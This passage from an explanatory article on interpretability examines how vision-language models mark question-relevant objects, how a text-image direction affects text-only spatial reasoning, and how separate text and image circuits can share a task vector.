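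Random directions were less effective, but they could sometimes change "yes" to "no" or 1 to 0, apparently by destroying the representation of the object. Song and colleagues therefore kept the reference direction below the strength at which random ones began to change answers. Changing 1 to 2 is more convincing than either of those changes, because damaging the representation of the blue cross shouldn't make the model count it as green.

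The question also affected how strongly the image tokens represented colour and shape. Asking Qwen to focus on shape moved an object's states further along the direction for its shape, and asking about colour did the same for its colour. For questions about position, the representation of the relevant object's attributes became stronger in the late layers, after the classifier could identify that object.

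When Song and colleagues froze the relevant object's tokens from a given layer onwards, the model became less confident in the right answer, even if the freezing began in the final layers. This fits poorly with Shanbhag and colleagues' claim that image states change little, if at all, though the two studies used different models and prompt orders. Freezing stops the colours and shapes from getting stronger in those tokens, but it also stops every other change, so the result doesn't establish how much of the lost confidence is due to the colours and shapes.

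Because of these results, comparisons between circuits need to treat prompt order as part of the task. A circuit can include components that use the question to mark relevant objects only if it is traced with the question before the picture. Song and colleagues did not test whether the same direction marks relevant words in a written list, so it is unknown whether the text and image versions share this signal.

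### A text–image direction in text-only reasoning

Training on images might also change how a model handles text when there is no picture. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, tested this by computing the direction from the average image representation to the average text representation:

$$v=\frac{\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}}{\lVert\mu_{\text{text}}-\mu_{\text{image}}\rVert}$$

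They gave the model text-only questions and, at chosen layers, replaced each state $h$ with

$$h-\alpha\,(h\cdot v)\,v$$

Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the state's entire component along $v$. For example, if $v$ is (1, 0) and $h$ is (3, 4), the new state is (0, 4).

In Chameleon-7B, removing the direction $v$ at layer 5 lowered accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on questions about moves on a grid and raised it by 5.6 points on true-or-false logic. Each task had 250 questions. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. Random directions might remove less of a state than $v$ does, so the researchers also tried directions that removed a similar amount, and these had almost no selective effect.

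They tested ten model versions from six families. In nine, the direction mattered more for tasks that invite the reader to imagine a scene than for tasks that only require manipulating symbols. In the tenth, Chameleon-30B, a direction computed from real images and text had this effect, but one computed from the model's token vectors did not. The results for some of the nine are less clear than those for Chameleon-7B. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the intervention barely affected the grid questions, and the main evidence comes from questions about coloured objects. In BAGEL, which also generates images, the intervention lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 53.6 points.

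Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on images introduced the dependence in Chameleon and strengthened an existing one in Qwen. For Chameleon, they point out that removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a text-only model, lowered accuracy on the grid questions by only 2 points. But Luo and colleagues list Chameleon among models trained without starting from existing representations. If its weights didn't come from LLaMA, we have no reason to expect a direction from one model to mean anything in the other, for the same reason that we can't copy GPT-2's activations into a Chinese model.

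The Qwen comparison is more informative because the vision-language models were built on text-only Qwen models. The direction also mattered in the text-only Qwen2.5-7B, where removing it hurt the spatial task 18.5 points more than the control. That model must have learned this dependence without images, so the direction may represent something about space or objects that can be learned from language alone. Training on images seems to have made the effect more selective. In the text-only base of Qwen3-VL-8B, removing the direction hurt the spatial task about 34 points more than the control, but every task lost at least about five points. In Qwen3-VL-8B itself, the difference was 30 points and the control tasks were unaffected.

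Zhang, Wang and colleagues say that their interventions don't identify which circuits write or read the signal. The model could therefore rely on this direction to answer a text question without using any component from an image circuit.

### How separate circuits can share a task vector

A shared task vector is compatible with Nikankin and colleagues' finding that text and image circuits overlap little. The vector appears at the last token, after the model has processed the examples, where they found the most overlap. They could also swap the query and generation parts of the text and image circuits, but not the parts that process the data.

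As with concepts patched between languages, the transfer can work without shared components. Suppose component A recognises country names, component B recognises flags, and examples of either kind lead to the same vector for "capital". If we patch the vector from text examples into a prompt with the French flag, later layers still produce "Paris", even though A is used only in the text run and B only in the flag run.

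The components that produce the vector could differ too. Luo and colleagues did not trace them, so we don't know whether the same heads infer the task from text examples and from picture examples. We can't tell from Nikankin and colleagues' circuits either, because both versions of their prompts stated the task in a written question. Finding out would require tracing the circuit that produces the vector from each kind of example, then swapping parts between the two circuits.

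It is also uncertain how much the models use the vector without a patch. When text examples came before a picture, the model formed a task vector at an earlier colon but mostly described the picture instead of doing the task. The patch therefore shows that the later layers can use the vector on a picture, but not that they normally do so in such a prompt.

The vector may also encode only part of the task. It might just make city names more likely. In a prompt with the French flag, "Paris" is the most likely city, so the model would answer correctly without representing the relation between a country and its capital. The logit lens words, "cities" and "headquarters", are consistent with both explanations. Comparing vectors for "capital" and "largest city" would help distinguish them, because both tasks call for a city but have different answers for Australia.
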